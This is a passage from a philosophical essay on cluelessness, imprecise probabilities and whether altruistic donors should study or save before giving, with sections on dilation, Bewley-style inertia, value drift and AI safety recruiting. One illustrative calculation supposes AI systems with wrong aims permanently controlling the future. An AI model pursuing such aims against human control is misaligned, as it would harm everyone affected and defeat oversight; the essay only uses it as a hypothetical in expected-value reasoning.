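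The theorem assumes a single probability function, free evidence and unchanged options, as in the donor's study. Evidence is free only if it also leaves the value of every outcome unchanged. Bradley and Steele point out that learning who the murderer is makes *Murder on the Orient Express* less enjoyable for someone about to read it.

The argument that learning helps also assumes that you will update by Bayes' rule and are certain that you will. Under this rule, your new probability for a claim is your old probability for it given the evidence. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that people who are unsure whether they will update this way can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant information.

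Months of study are not free, so the donor already fails one of these conditions. Even if study were free and had no side effects, she would still have a representor instead of a single probability function.

### How evidence can blur a judgment

Suppose you have a fair coin and no idea whether some proposition is true, such as "a larger population would be good in the long run". For every x between 0 and 1, one of your probability functions gives the proposition probability x, and the proposition is independent of the coin on all of them. A friend who knows whether the proposition is true tosses the coin out of your sight. She tells you only whether the two match, which they do if the coin landed heads and the proposition is true, or if it landed tails and the proposition is false.

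Under each function, the probability of a match is 0.5x + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.5, and the probability of heads and a match is 0.5x. So if your friend reports a match, your probability of heads becomes 0.5x / 0.5 = x. If she reports a mismatch, it becomes 1 − x. Since x could be anything from 0 to 1, either report changes your probability of heads from exactly 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1.

This effect is called dilation, and Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed it in 1993. It can also occur without a mischievous friend. Suppose a project is equally likely to raise the population or to lower it by the same amount. The donor doesn't know which change would be good, but the probability that the project makes the good one is exactly one half. Then a demographer shows that the project will raise the population. The probability that it does good is now the donor's probability that a larger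 population is good, which is imprecise, so she is clueless about a project she could assess before.

In Greaves's terms, the demographer has turned simple cluelessness into complex cluelessness. The donor knew no more about population before the study, but her uncertainty cancelled out because the project was as likely to affect population in one direction as in the other. Dilation may therefore be a reasonable response to the evidence, but it makes her decision harder.

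### Paying to stay ignorant

Bradley and Steele change the urn example so that dilation affects the bet. Each urn still holds ten marbles, with ten of each colour overall, but you have no idea how the colours are divided between the urns. Black has a probability of one half and the bet is worth 1 until you learn which urn the coin toss selected, after which the bet is worth anything from −1 to 3.

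Suppose you follow Γ-maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the highest minimum expected value. If you learn the urn, you refuse the bet, because its minimum expected value is −1 and refusing is worth 0. If you don't learn the urn, you take the bet, which is worth 1. You would therefore pay any fee below 1 to avoid learning the urn. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Seidenfeld described similar cases in 2008. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, likewise argue that people with sets of probabilities are sometimes better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant.

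The maximality rule gives a milder result. After you learn the urn, it permits you either to bet or to refuse, so you can't predict what you will do. Under the function on which the first urn is all black and the second all white, betting is worth 3 at the first urn and −1 at the second, and refusing is worth 0 at both. Learning is then worth 1.5, 1, 0 or −0.5, depending on your later choices. Paying a small fee to avoid learning is worth slightly less than 1, which falls inside that range, so neither option is clearly better. Bradley and Steele conclude that you may either learn or pay to avoid learning.

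They also prove that the maximality rule never requires anyone to avoid free evidence. Whatever you learn, the action that is best under a given probability function remains permissible. If you would always choose that action, Good's theorem implies that learning has at least as high an expected value under that function as not learning. Avoiding the evidence therefore can't be better than every permissible way of acting on it. They think no plausible rule for imprecise beliefs does better, and settle for the principle that avoiding free evidence should never be the only permissible choice.

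That is enough to defend imprecise probabilities against the charge of absurdity, but it doesn't help the donor much, because she wanted a reason to study and Bradley and Steele show only that studying is permissible.

Changing how people update doesn't easily solve the problem either. *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty* (Beissner and Zierhut, 2022) models markets in which traders have sets of probabilities. Traders who update every probability function in their set by Bayes' rule may experience dilation. A maximum-likelihood rule avoids dilation, but traders' later decisions may then conflict with their earlier plans.

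A better response is to decide beforehand what you will do after learning. This removes the danger in the urn example, which comes from what you might do with the evidence. Bradley and Steele compare the functions in a representor to members of a committee. Each member would want to know the urn if she alone controlled the later bet. They disagree about learning only because none of them controls what the committee will do afterwards. If you could decide in advance to take the bet whichever urn the coin picks, then under every function learning would be worth 1 and paying to avoid it would be worth less.

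### How far the range has to narrow

Evidence often narrows a range instead of widening it. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, considers repeated tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. A probability function starts with some probability γ of heads and has a second number, λ, for how slowly it responds to evidence. After n tosses with h heads, its probability of heads on the next toss is:

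(γλ + h) / (λ + n)

Suppose someone's representor contains a function for every γ between 0 and 1, with λ fixed at 2. After 8 tosses with 6 heads, her probabilities for heads on the next toss range from 0.6 to 0.8. After 98 tosses with 74 heads, they range from 0.74 to 0.76. But if she also includes every value of λ, however large, some of her functions will hardly change, and her range will stay at 0 to 1 no matter how many times she tosses the coin. Philosophers call this problem belief inertia. Bradley argues that it does not affect a large class of imprecise beliefs.

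People with imprecise beliefs can learn if they exclude the probability functions that respond least to evidence and can observe results. The donor can do this for the number of children who sleep under nets, but will have no observations of the nets' effects in the year 3000.

The donor might still learn by thinking of something new. In the epidemic model of Grant and colleagues, the policy-maker's two figures merged into one when she thought of household size. More generally in the model, a new fact only makes her update each probability function separately, but each new factor she thinks of halves the set of functions, until full awareness leaves only one. This is the reverse of dilation, and it would be encouraging for anyone who studies neglected considerations. But the model assumes that a fully aware policy-maker would have one correct set of probabilities, and that her present functions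 are exactly what she would believe given each possible answer to the questions she has missed. The donor has no reason to think these assumptions hold for her own representor.

Even a much narrower range may not help her under the maximality rule. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni 2025) gives an example, with figures made up for illustration, about AI control, which means preventing AI systems from doing harm even if they have the wrong aims. In one version, the work lowers the probability of a future permanently controlled by such systems by two percentage points. One point goes to a future shaped by benevolent people, 0.1 to one shaped by malevolent people, and 0.9 to all other futures. The AI-controlled future has a value of 0.7, the malevolent one −0.2, and those other futures 0.

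Change in expected value = −0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × B + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = 0.01B − 0.0142

Here B is the value of the benevolent future, which DiGiovanni puts anywhere from 0.2 to 2. The work is worth +0.0058 if B is 2 and −0.0122 if B is 0.2, and it breaks even at 1.42. Research showing that B is at least 1 would remove almost half the range, but the donor would still be unable to compare the work with doing nothing. Even with all the other figures fixed, she would have to rule out every value up to 1.42 to favour the work.

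### A decision at crunch time

DiGiovanni's most direct challenge to studying first is the case of a person who will face an important decision at "crunch time". If she doesn't prepare, she will do something neither better nor worse than doing nothing, but if she thinks hard beforehand, she will find and choose something better than doing nothing under every function. This challenge doesn't depend on dilation, bad research or side effects.

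He gives no numbers, but these fit his description. Call the unprepared action Y and the prepared one X.

| What the donor does | Hopeful function | Gloomy function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doesn't prepare, later does Y | 10 | −5 |
| Prepares, later does X | 1 | 1 |
| Doesn't prepare, later does nothing | 0 | 0 |

Preparing leads the donor to X, and not preparing leads her to Y. X is worse than Y under the hopeful function and better under the gloomy one, so the two are incomparable. She therefore has no reason to prepare, even though preparing got her what she wanted, an action that would do good whichever function she used.

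This is surprising because altruists often search for an action that is reliably better than doing nothing, as if finding one were enough. DiGiovanni argues that the alternative to X is whatever she would otherwise have done, which need not be nothing. He acknowledges that the case is simplified and that a principle other than comparing expected values might justify further thought.

A donor with precise probabilities wouldn't have this problem. If she gave the two functions equal weight, Y would be worth 2.5 and X would be worth 1, so she would do Y whether or not she had prepared, and discovering X would do her no harm.

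### Preparing without giving up the default

The donor with a representor doesn't have to choose X either. She can plan to prepare and then do Y unless some option beats Y under every function. A short derivation, which does not come from DiGiovanni or the other works discussed here, shows that this plan is never worse than doing Y without preparing.

Let p be any function in her representor and e anything she might learn by preparing. She updates each function by Bayes' rule.

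If nothing beats Y after e: V_p(plan | e) = V_p(Y | e)

If some option Z beats Y after e: V_p(plan | e) = V_p(Z | e) > V_p(Y | e)

The plan does at least as well as Y after every possible result. Averaging over the results, with the probabilities that p gives them, therefore yields:

V_p(plan) ≥ V_p(Y), for every p in P

If every probability function gives some chance of a result that would lead her to switch, the plan is strictly better than Y under all of them, so the maximality rule favours preparing.

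With the numbers above, X doesn't beat Y, so the donor who finds only X goes ahead with Y and gains nothing. In a second case, she also has a 20 per cent chance of finding Z, which is worth 11 under the hopeful function and −4 under the gloomy one.

| Plan | Hopeful function | Gloomy function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Don't prepare, do Y | 10 | −5 |
| Prepare, then do Y unless something beats it, with no chance of finding Z | 10 | −5 |
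| The same plan, with a 20% chance of finding Z | 10.2 | −4.8 |

The last plan is better than the first by 0.2 under both functions, although the donor still has no idea whether Y does good. Dilation can't harm her either, because a wider range makes it harder for anything to beat Y, so she is more likely to stay with it. In the urn example, her default is to take the bet. Nothing she learns about the urn makes refusing better under every function, so she takes the bet and ends up with 1, as she would have without learning.

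In the crunch-time case, preparing is incomparable with not preparing because the donor switches to X without a reason to prefer it. So the case does not show that preparing is pointless.

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a similar rule for a different purpose. In Bewley (2002), *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, which he first circulated in 1986, people have sets of probability functions and keep to the status quo unless an alternative is better under every function in the set. He used this inertia assumption to explain why investors avoid opportunities they find hard to evaluate, and why people who disagree about the future rarely bet on it. Inertia also protects people from losing money in a cycle of trades, because they move only to options they prefer. Someone who chooses haphazardly among incomparable options might pay a little to swap A for B, B for C and C for A, and end up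 where she started with less money.

In Bewley's simplest version, the status quo is whatever a person had planned before an unexpected alternative appeared. The donor's status quo might be Y or doing nothing. In both cases, preparing is at least as good as not preparing, provided she uses the same status quo throughout.

| Default | Result without preparing | Result with preparing | Is preparing better? |
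| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Y | Y (10, −5) | Y (10, −5) | Equally good |
| Doing nothing | Nothing (0, 0) | X (1, 1) | Yes |
| None | Y (10, −5) | X (1, 1) | Incomparable |

If doing nothing is her default, she won't do Y when unprepared, because Y isn't better than doing nothing under the gloomy function. Preparing then gives her a certain gain of 1. The bottom row shows DiGiovanni's case, in which she chooses one incomparable option when unprepared and switches to another when prepared.

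Bewley says that rationality permits inertia but does not require it. A person could just as rationally choose an option that is incomparable with the status quo. The donor may therefore adopt a default, and has a reason to if she expects to learn, but DiGiovanni is not wrong to describe someone who has no default.

### What the plan needs

She has to keep to the plan. This is easier for her than for Odysseus, Bradley and Steele's example of someone who can't trust his later self. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because the sirens' song would make him want to jump overboard. The donor's later self will have no overall preference for X over Y, so she never has to do something she thinks is worse to follow the plan. But X is safe under both functions and Y might do harm, so she may well be tempted to do X. Suppose she has a 20 per cent chance of finding Z, as before, and some chance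 of doing X if she doesn't find it. The plan stops being better under the hopeful function once her chance of doing X in that case exceeds about 2.8 per cent.

Y also has to remain available. She can tolerate only about a 2 per cent risk that Y and its improved version Z will both be gone by the time she finishes preparing, in which case she would do nothing. That is a small margin for a study lasting months, though it would be larger if she had a better chance of finding Z or if Z were much better than Y.

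An agent can follow the plan only if she knows what Y is. A donor could write down where she would give her $10,000 today and keep to that choice unless her research leads her to an option that is better under every function. DiGiovanni's example is harder because crunch time may be years away, and the agent may not know now what she would do then.

The derivation also assumes that the donor updates the functions she already has. If she instead discovers an important consideration and rebuilds her representor around it, Z might beat Y under all her new functions but not under all her old ones. She may trust her later judgment more than her present one, as advocates of building capacity think she should, but she then needs another reason for that trust because the derivation no longer provides one.

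The hardest condition to meet is finding something like Z. A project that does the same work as Y more efficiently won't qualify. If it doubles all of Y's effects, it is worth 20 under the hopeful function and −10 under the gloomy one, which makes it incomparable with Y. A bednet that saves twice as many children may also double the population effects that made the original net hard to judge. A net that irritates the skin less might qualify, because it adds a benefit without obviously changing who survives. For the same reason, the plan supports studying more strongly than saving, since extra money often just buys more of the same project.

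DiGiovanni would go further. Any two real projects differ in countless ways, and his empirical premise implies that nobody understands these differences well enough to say that one project beats the other under every function. If he is right, the donor will never find Z, so preparing is only as good as not preparing, and even a tiny cost would make it worse. If he is wrong often enough to give her the example's 20 per cent chance of finding Z, preparing is ahead by 0.2, but side effects that might be worth −0.3 would still make it incomparable with doing Y straight away.

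### Whether impartial aims are a special case

DiGiovanni's conclusion seems at odds with ordinary experience, in which people who learn before they act usually do better. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* draws on the tension between cluelessness and instrumental convergence to ask why impartial altruists should be the exception.

The essay concedes that knowledge has costs and that dilation can occur, but doubts that these problems are worse for altruists than for anyone else. DiGiovanni warned that reflection may lead a person's future self to attempt something worse. The essay replies that a future self only has to be similar enough to the present one for learning to be a good bet. It compares this to the case of a medical student, who also changes as she studies and sometimes learns things that mislead her.

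The author also compares learning with resting, which changes the world about as little. Someone who studies may miss an opportunity she would have found by resting, but this can happen whatever her goals are. People combine study with food and sleep in ways that serve them better than doing only one of these forever. If impartial altruists can't justify even this combination, they can't say whether it is better for them to stay alive and learn, which the author finds hard to believe.

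DiGiovanni answers that an action's total consequences are unusually sensitive to what we are unaware of, unlike the effects of a sandwich on the person who eats it. In a passage the essay quotes, he adds that unintended effects could easily move "the large-scale levers on the future" in either direction.

A doctor's training shows why the scope of a goal matters. Suppose a month of study will benefit her patients by 1 unit. It will also change what she buys, whom she meets and what her colleagues do, with effects on the rest of the world worth between −3 and +2. If she cares only about her patients, the month is worth 1 under every function. If she cares about everyone, it is worth between −2 and 3, and she can't say whether it is better than a month of rest. She learns the same things in both cases, but the narrower goal excludes most of the consequences.

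This answers the author's question about what makes impartial altruism different, and explains why learning can be harder for altruists to justify even if it works similarly in every field. But it does not show that the difference is large enough to matter. If the effects on the rest of the world were worth between −0.5 and +0.5, the month would still be worth at least 0.5 to an impartial doctor. Counting effects on everyone can also increase the benefit of learning, because medical discoveries help far more people than one doctor's patients.

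The author suggests looking at smaller-scale goals to find where cluelessness begins. Researchers could start with the health of one village over a year, then extend the goal to a country over a decade and to the world over a century. At each step, they would take acting straight away as the baseline and compare the benefits of studying first with the range of its other effects. DiGiovanni's view predicts that the range will outgrow the benefits well before the scope includes everyone who will ever live. If the two grow together, he would need to explain why this should change at larger scales.

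Donors could run another test themselves. Before a period of research, each donor would write down her default gift and the probability functions she takes seriously. Afterwards, she would record whether she had found a gift that was better under all of those functions. If almost nobody had switched after several years, people who follow the maximality rule would have little to gain from research, even if it had no side effects.

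## How small the side effects are, and whether successors keep the aim

A donor who learns something useful still has to weigh that gain against the other effects of her saving and studying. In the research example, where she led by 1.3, she stayed ahead across the whole range when side effects were worth between −1 and +2, but not when they were worth between −3 and +2. Both ranges were invented. Nobody can measure the true total of the side effects, but people can trace where saved money goes, who hears about private research and what a single conversation leads to. They can also count how many altruists still hold their aims after five or ten years.

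### What doing nothing involves

The donor's $10,000 has side effects whatever she does with it. In a bank account it supports lending, and in a share fund it supports share prices. If she spends it on a new kitchen, it pays a carpenter. Even keeping it as banknotes in a drawer has an effect, because she buys less and leaves slightly more for other people to buy. Earlier examples gave doing nothing a value of 0 only as a point of comparison, not because it has no effects.

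A footprint is therefore the difference in side effects between two courses of action. Suppose that, compared with leaving the money in a current account, saving in a fund has side effects worth between −0.2 and +0.2, while buying bednets has side effects worth between −3 and +2. Before side effects, saving is 1.3 units better than either leaving the money in the account or buying nets. Under some probability functions, the side effects of saving are bad and those of nets are good, and under others the reverse is true.

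| Alternative to saving | Lead of saving, with side effects |
| --- | --- |
| Leaving the money in her account | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Buying bednets now | −0.9 to 4.5 |

Saving beats leaving the money where it is, but under the maximality rule it is incomparable with buying bednets. Almost all of the second range comes from the nets, and it would still run from −0.7 to 4.3 if saving had no side effects. A low footprint can therefore give the donor a reason to prefer saving to other options with small side effects, but not to a gift whose effects she can't weigh. Showing that saving beats giving now would require knowing more about the gift.

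### Where saved money goes

Someone who puts $10,000 into a share fund usually buys existing shares from another investor, so the companies receive nothing directly. Her purchase slightly raises their share prices, which makes it a little cheaper for them to raise money later. If ten cents of each dollar ends up as extra investment, and AI companies make up a fifth of the fund, then AI companies invest an extra $200 because of her.

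She can compare that accidental $200 with what her successors will do on purpose. Suppose they spend the $10,000 trying to improve how governments regulate AI, and each dollar they spend changes the long-run outcome as much as an accidental dollar does. If they push in the right direction with probability q, their expected effect equals that of spending $10,000 × (2q − 1) in a way that is certain to push in the right direction.

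| Chance that successors push the right way | Deliberate effect | Total, with $200 of unknown direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | $2,000 | $1,800 to $2,200 |
| 52% | $400 | $200 to $600 |
| 51% | $200 | $0 to $400 |
| 50.5% | $100 | −$100 to $300 |

On these figures, the side effect outweighs the intended one only if her successors do barely better than a coin toss at choosing the right direction. DiGiovanni doubts that even well-informed people can tell which direction is right, so he might include 49 per cent in the range of possible success rates. The deliberate effect could then be harmful by itself, and moving the money out of AI shares wouldn't help. So for a saver, much of the disagreement is about what her successors will know. The calculation leaves out channels that nobody has thought of, and it fails if a dollar has far more effect by accident than when it is spent deliberately.

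Imitation is the other main channel. In DiGiovanni's story, a saver's example leads other people to save, and they miss a chance to do good. Some organisations encourage imitation and estimate how much they cause. Giving What We Can, for example, asks people to pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, estimated that the average pledger gives about $100,000 between signing and retirement. He credited the organisation with about $15,000 of that, after discounts for time, for less effective charities and for gifts people would have made anyway. A donor who tells nobody about her savings has no comparable influence, but she might if she writes a popular essay in praise of patience, and the essay could easily have a larger effect than her own $10,000.

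### Private research

Research that a donor never shares affects the world only through what she does later. If she shares it selectively, anyone who reads a draft can also pass it on. Suppose she shows a finding to five colleagues, and each has a 5 per cent chance per year of letting it out. The chance that it is still private after ten years is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. With two colleagues and a yearly chance of 1 per cent each, the chance of it staying private that long is about 82 per cent.

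How much a leak matters depends on the subject. A comparison of two charities will mostly move donations between them, but technical work on AI can have larger effects. A commenter on the essay *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) worried about methods that make today's AI systems behave reliably but won't work on much stronger ones. The commenter argued that such methods could speed up AI development without making its later stages any safer.

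Secrecy can also make research less accurate, because colleagues can't correct a draft they never see. In the research example, a fall in accuracy from 70 to 60 per cent cut the gain over acting now from 1.3 to 0.4. A donor who keeps her work to herself might lose that much to avoid side effects that could have been good.

The effect of her research also depends on what she would otherwise do with her evenings. If she would have read novels, the research may change where she gives for the rest of her life. It will change much less if she would have read about the same charities anyway, only less carefully.

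### A few chosen contacts

DiGiovanni also counts connections with a few influential, like-minded people as low-footprint, but even a few contacts can have large effects. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* includes accounts by people in the field of how they entered it, and several mention a single meeting. Adam Kaufman, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks he probably owes his job to a conversation in a hot tub with its chief executive. Max Nadeau planned to spend three days in California, stayed six weeks as a teaching assistant and later became a grantmaker. Neel Nanda expected to go into finance. In his second year at university, he had a call with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which persuaded him to stop waiting for certainty and put him in touch with people working on AI safety.

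The grantmaker chose these stories to illustrate success, and people are poor judges of what would have happened without a particular meeting. Even so, the stories count against calling such contacts low-footprint. If one conversation can redirect a career, it can redirect it towards something harmful. An influential contact may be less likely to change jobs, but her decisions affect more people. Of the three kinds of quiet capacity building, this one seems the hardest to call quiet.

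### What recruiting people has done

High-footprint work is better documented, because its purpose is to change what other people do. In 2020 and 2023, Coefficient Giving's team surveyed people who worked on catastrophic risks or were likely to. When asked to list, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers, 60 per cent of the 2023 respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding.

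| Influence (2023) | Respondents, of 329 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |

The essay acknowledges weaknesses in these figures. The team found some respondents through the organisations it was evaluating, and people may have thought of those organisations because the organisations' funder was asking. The answers mostly reflect events between 2020 and 2022. The figures are decent evidence that deliberate efforts change careers. But respondents included employees of AI companies, and the survey couldn't establish whether the world is better off because they went there.

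One commenter on the essay argued that earlier efforts to recruit people worried about AI led, loosely speaking, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If those companies count, the commenter thought, such efforts have probably done far more harm than good so far. The grantmaker replied that anyone who blames the recruiters for the companies should also credit them for the movement concerned with catastrophic risk. Without that movement, the grantmaker said, AI might have arrived slightly later, but people would have faced it with less awareness of the risks.

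Habryka, another participant, found a net loss plausible but not obvious. He thinks some recruiting is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. By his rough test, recruiting is bad if it puts people where their incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, and good if their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. A safety researcher's job at a leading AI company could therefore count as harmful, although the essay presents one such job as a success.

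Counting jobs doesn't resolve this, because the outcome depends more on how much harm a capabilities researcher does relative to the good a safety researcher does, which nobody has measured. A commenter from MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, reported that its alumni hold about eight safety jobs for every job advancing AI capabilities. Another commenter cited an analysis in which 78 per cent worked on alignment and 1.4 per cent on capabilities, or about 56 to one. Even at eight to one, the programme does well if one safety researcher makes up for a hundred capabilities researchers, which was the MATS commenter's best guess. But if one capabilities researcher cancels out the work of ten safety researchers, every nine people placed do net harm equal to losing the work of two safety researchers.

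FTX is a simpler case. Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who had set out to earn money to give away, built it into one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges. His plan to gather resources seemed very successful until November 2022, when FTX ran out of money to repay its customers. A year later, a jury convicted him of fraud. Seven of the 329 respondents to Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey named FTX's charitable fund among their main influences.

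The damage spread to people who had nothing to do with the exchange. *Updates on community health survey results*, by the research group Rethink Priorities, reports that 46 per cent of respondents wanted effective altruism to change further because of the collapse, while 26 per cent disagreed. Trust in some of the movement's main organisations was slightly lower than just after the news broke. The grantmaker at Coefficient Giving counts Bankman-Fried's actions among the movement's substantial harms, but still judges its work on catastrophic risks very positive on balance.

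FTX is poor evidence about a donor with an index fund, who holds nobody else's deposits, but it is more relevant to the idea that money serves almost any goal. Thorstad's concern for other people and the law would stop him from robbing a bank. But an altruist who values money mainly for its enormous future uses always has an argument for overriding such concerns, and the argument gets stronger as the sums grow. The donor would do well to treat honesty as a limit on how she gathers resources, which she can do without a view about the far future.

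### Whether people keep their aims

Savings and research notes help the donor's cause only if whoever later controls them, including her future self, still wants what she wants now. Vinding regards this as an ordinary question of psychology and points to people such as the philosopher Peter Singer, who has written about giving and animal suffering for more than five decades. But Vinding could pick Singer only because his commitment had lasted, so studies that choose people first and then follow them are more informative.

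*Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) followed a national sample in New Zealand. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) surveyed young adults three times at four-year intervals. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used surveys of German peace activists and sympathisers, whose average age rose from 28 to 46 during the study. All three looked at whether people keep their positions relative to one another. The usual measure is a correlation, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same position and 0 if earlier positions don't predict later ones.

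| Study | Sample | Length | Stability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Milfont and colleagues | 3,962 people aged 25 to 75 | 3 years | High, except for women's attachment to tradition and security after age 50 |
| Vecchione and colleagues | 270 people aged 20 to 28 | 8 years | Average correlation of 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four |
| Smallenbroek and colleagues | 242 activists and sympathisers | 18 years | Correlations of 0.48 to 0.69 between successive surveys, for concern for others |

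Concern for others, which psychologists call "self-transcendence", rose among the activists from an estimated 6.19 to 6.41 on a scale from 0 to 8. Smallenbroek and colleagues also found that it increased with age in a representative German sample covering 26 years, and it rose among Vecchione's young adults too. So there is no sign that people generally become more selfish between their twenties and their forties.

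Individuals' scores change a good deal, however. A correlation of 0.48 means that activists who scored one standard deviation above the average in their early forties would score, on average, only about half a standard deviation above it four years later. Some of this change is noise, because the survey measured concern for others with two items, helpfulness and protection of the environment. About 55 per cent of the variation over the 18 years came from lasting differences between people, and the rest from changes in each person's answers.

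The activists who stayed in the study may also have been unusually steady. The researchers collected 3,499 questionnaires in 1985, and 1,492 of the young people left an address, but the analysis covers only 242. Someone who had lost interest in peace activism had less reason to keep answering. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* notes that most studies of this kind cover three years or less and rely on whoever was easy to recruit.

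None of these studies measured the donor's kind of altruism. Self-transcendence includes care for one's own family and friends as well as for strangers, so a woman who has a child and stops donating might score higher on it than before. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen et al., 2022) lists parenthood among the events that can change an adult's values, along with marriage, leaving school, retirement, war and economic crisis. The donor can reasonably expect to care about others at 46, but these studies don't show whether she will still want to spend her savings on strangers who will live in the distant future.

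### How many people leave effective altruism

Estimates of how many people leave effective altruism are closer to her question but much rougher. *More empirical data on value drift* (Todd, 2020) collected six of them. The earliest, from *Empirical data on value drift*, was based on one man's list of people he knew. Todd's own best evidence came from the attendance list of a 2014 retreat, which he and his colleagues used to check what each person was doing six years later. *EA Survey 2018* (Wildeford) compared the number of people who had answered earlier surveys with the number who later reported having joined effective altruism by then.

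The yearly rates below assume that people leave at a constant pace.

| Group | Left or gave less | Period | Yearly rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speakers at the 2014 retreat | 1 of 24 | 6 years | 0.7% |
| Everyone at the retreat | 10 of 69 | 6 years | 2.6% |
| Acquaintances giving the equivalent of half their income | 7 of 16 | 5 years | 11% |
| Acquaintances giving about a tenth | 14 of 22 | 5 years | 18% |
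| Survey respondents | About 40% | 4 years | 12% |
| Giving What We Can pledgers | About 70% | 5 years | 21% |

These rows don't all count the same thing. Most of the seven acquaintances who stopped giving half their income still gave about a tenth, and only about two of the sixteen left altogether. In the survey figure, anyone who stopped filling in surveys counts as having left. When Wildeford tracked people by email address instead, only 15 per cent of the 2015 respondents reappeared in 2018, but many others had probably changed address or not given one.

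The last row is the most relevant to money. Whitfield found that only about 30 per cent of pledgers were still recording donations five years after they signed. Recording is optional, so some may have kept giving without recording it, but surveys of those who had stopped recording gave no clear sign that most were still donating. Giving What We Can's previous evaluation had found that average donations held steady or rose. Its newest, the *2025 Impact evaluation*, found that pledgers drop out even faster than Whitfield had estimated, although those who stay give more over time.

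Todd thinks social ties explain much of the difference between groups. He guessed that about 10 per cent of the most engaged and best-connected altruists would become less involved within five years, compared with 40 per cent of pledgers who had little other contact with the movement. He expected the rates to fall after that. He also warned that the movement had not yet been through a major scandal, and FTX collapsed two years later.

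People can leave a movement and keep its aims, as when someone stops attending conferences but still gives to the same charities. A person who saves and studies alone has a small footprint, but if Todd is right about social ties, she is also the kind of person most likely to drift from her aims. Friends who share those aims would help her keep them, but each friendship is another way for her to affect the world.

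In the research example, studying first beat acting now only if successors had more than about a 43 per cent chance of following the plan. After ten years, 81 per cent of people would still be as involved at Todd's rate for the well-connected, and 36 per cent at his rate for isolated pledgers. Over months of study, the share would stay above 43 per cent at either rate, but over decades of saving alone it would fall below that.

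### Whether institutions keep their founders' aims

A donor who doesn't trust her future self can hand the money to trustees. In *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, Dickens's reasons for discounting money that altruists save include value drift, extinction, expropriation and changes in the available opportunities. Foundations are the obvious place to look for value drift.

The most famous case is the Ford Foundation. Henry Ford II, the founder's grandson, resigned as a trustee, and the news made the front page of the New York Times in January 1977. Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the Fords* quotes his resignation letter, which asked the trustees to consider what the foundation owed to the economic system that had made it possible. Many people have read the letter as a protest against the foundation's drift from its original aim.

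Joel Fleishman, a scholar of philanthropy, disputes that reading in HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2018). He argues that conservative groups distrust perpetual foundations because they expect any drift to be leftward. The Capital Research Center, an advocacy group on the other side, replied with the example of the Henry Ford Hospital. McGeorge Bundy, the foundation's president, first refused to support it because hospitals weren't part of the foundation's programme. After a board member intervened, the foundation gave $100 million, and Bundy made clear there would be no more.

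Whether this was drift depends on what the founders wanted. According to Fortune (2024), the foundation's mission is to promote "the public welfare", which is broad enough for trustees to defend almost any grant. The donor's own goal is also welfare, so she would have the same problem. Narrower instructions would make it harder for her successors to stray, but also harder for them to act on what they learn.

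Trustees who have drifted from a founder's aims sometimes return to them. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Protecting Your Legacy Chapter 8* (2022) describes a five-year effort to restore the Daniels Fund to the intentions of its founder, Bill Daniels. Directors closed regional offices, and they read his letters and studied his past gifts so they could put his wishes in writing. They had plenty of material to work from, but successors in 200 years may not. Other disputes go to court, such as the Robertson family's case against Princeton and the Newcomb heirs' case against Tulane, both mentioned in Miree and Smith's *The Unraveling of Donor Intent*.

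People who advise donors or campaign for their rights chose most of these examples, and satisfied families don't sue. Nobody here has counted the foundations that kept to their purpose, so the cases show that drift happens but not how often. Some of the drift may be improvement. If the donor expects her successors to know more than she does, she should expect some of their decisions to look like betrayals to her.

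Money can also shrink without any misconduct. *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?* discusses the estate of Wellington R. Burt, whose trustees invested for almost a century with no scandal or expropriation and made only small payments. After inflation, about $400 million became about $100 million, a loss of roughly 1.4 per cent a year during a period when American shares did extremely well. It also considers waqfs, Islamic charitable endowments, many of which have closed. If one government shuts a thousand of them in one year, that is closer to one piece of evidence than to a thousand. If such seizures happen about once every 200 years, the yearly risk is only 0.5 per cent, even if no waqf survives.

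### Which strategies past discoveries have overturned

Vinding's argument for quiet capacity building also relies on past discoveries, which he thinks have overturned the case for specific large-scale interventions more often than the case for research and saving. The debate has produced examples of both kinds of reversal.

| Strategy | Why it might backfire | Who raised it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eating less beef | People eat more chicken and fish, so more animals suffer | Tomasik, then DiGiovanni |
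| Stunning farmed shrimp | Buyers switch to farmed fish, with worse effects on soil animals | A commenter on Clifton's essay |
| Warning the public about AI | Some listeners decide to build it | DiGiovanni |
| Making a computer science department more efficient | AI arrives sooner | Bostrom |
| Recruiting people worried about AI | Some of them start AI companies | A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* |
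| Investing in AI shares to give more later | The investment speeds up the problem | *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* |
| Searching for an elixir of life | The alchemists discover gunpowder | A participant in *AMA* |

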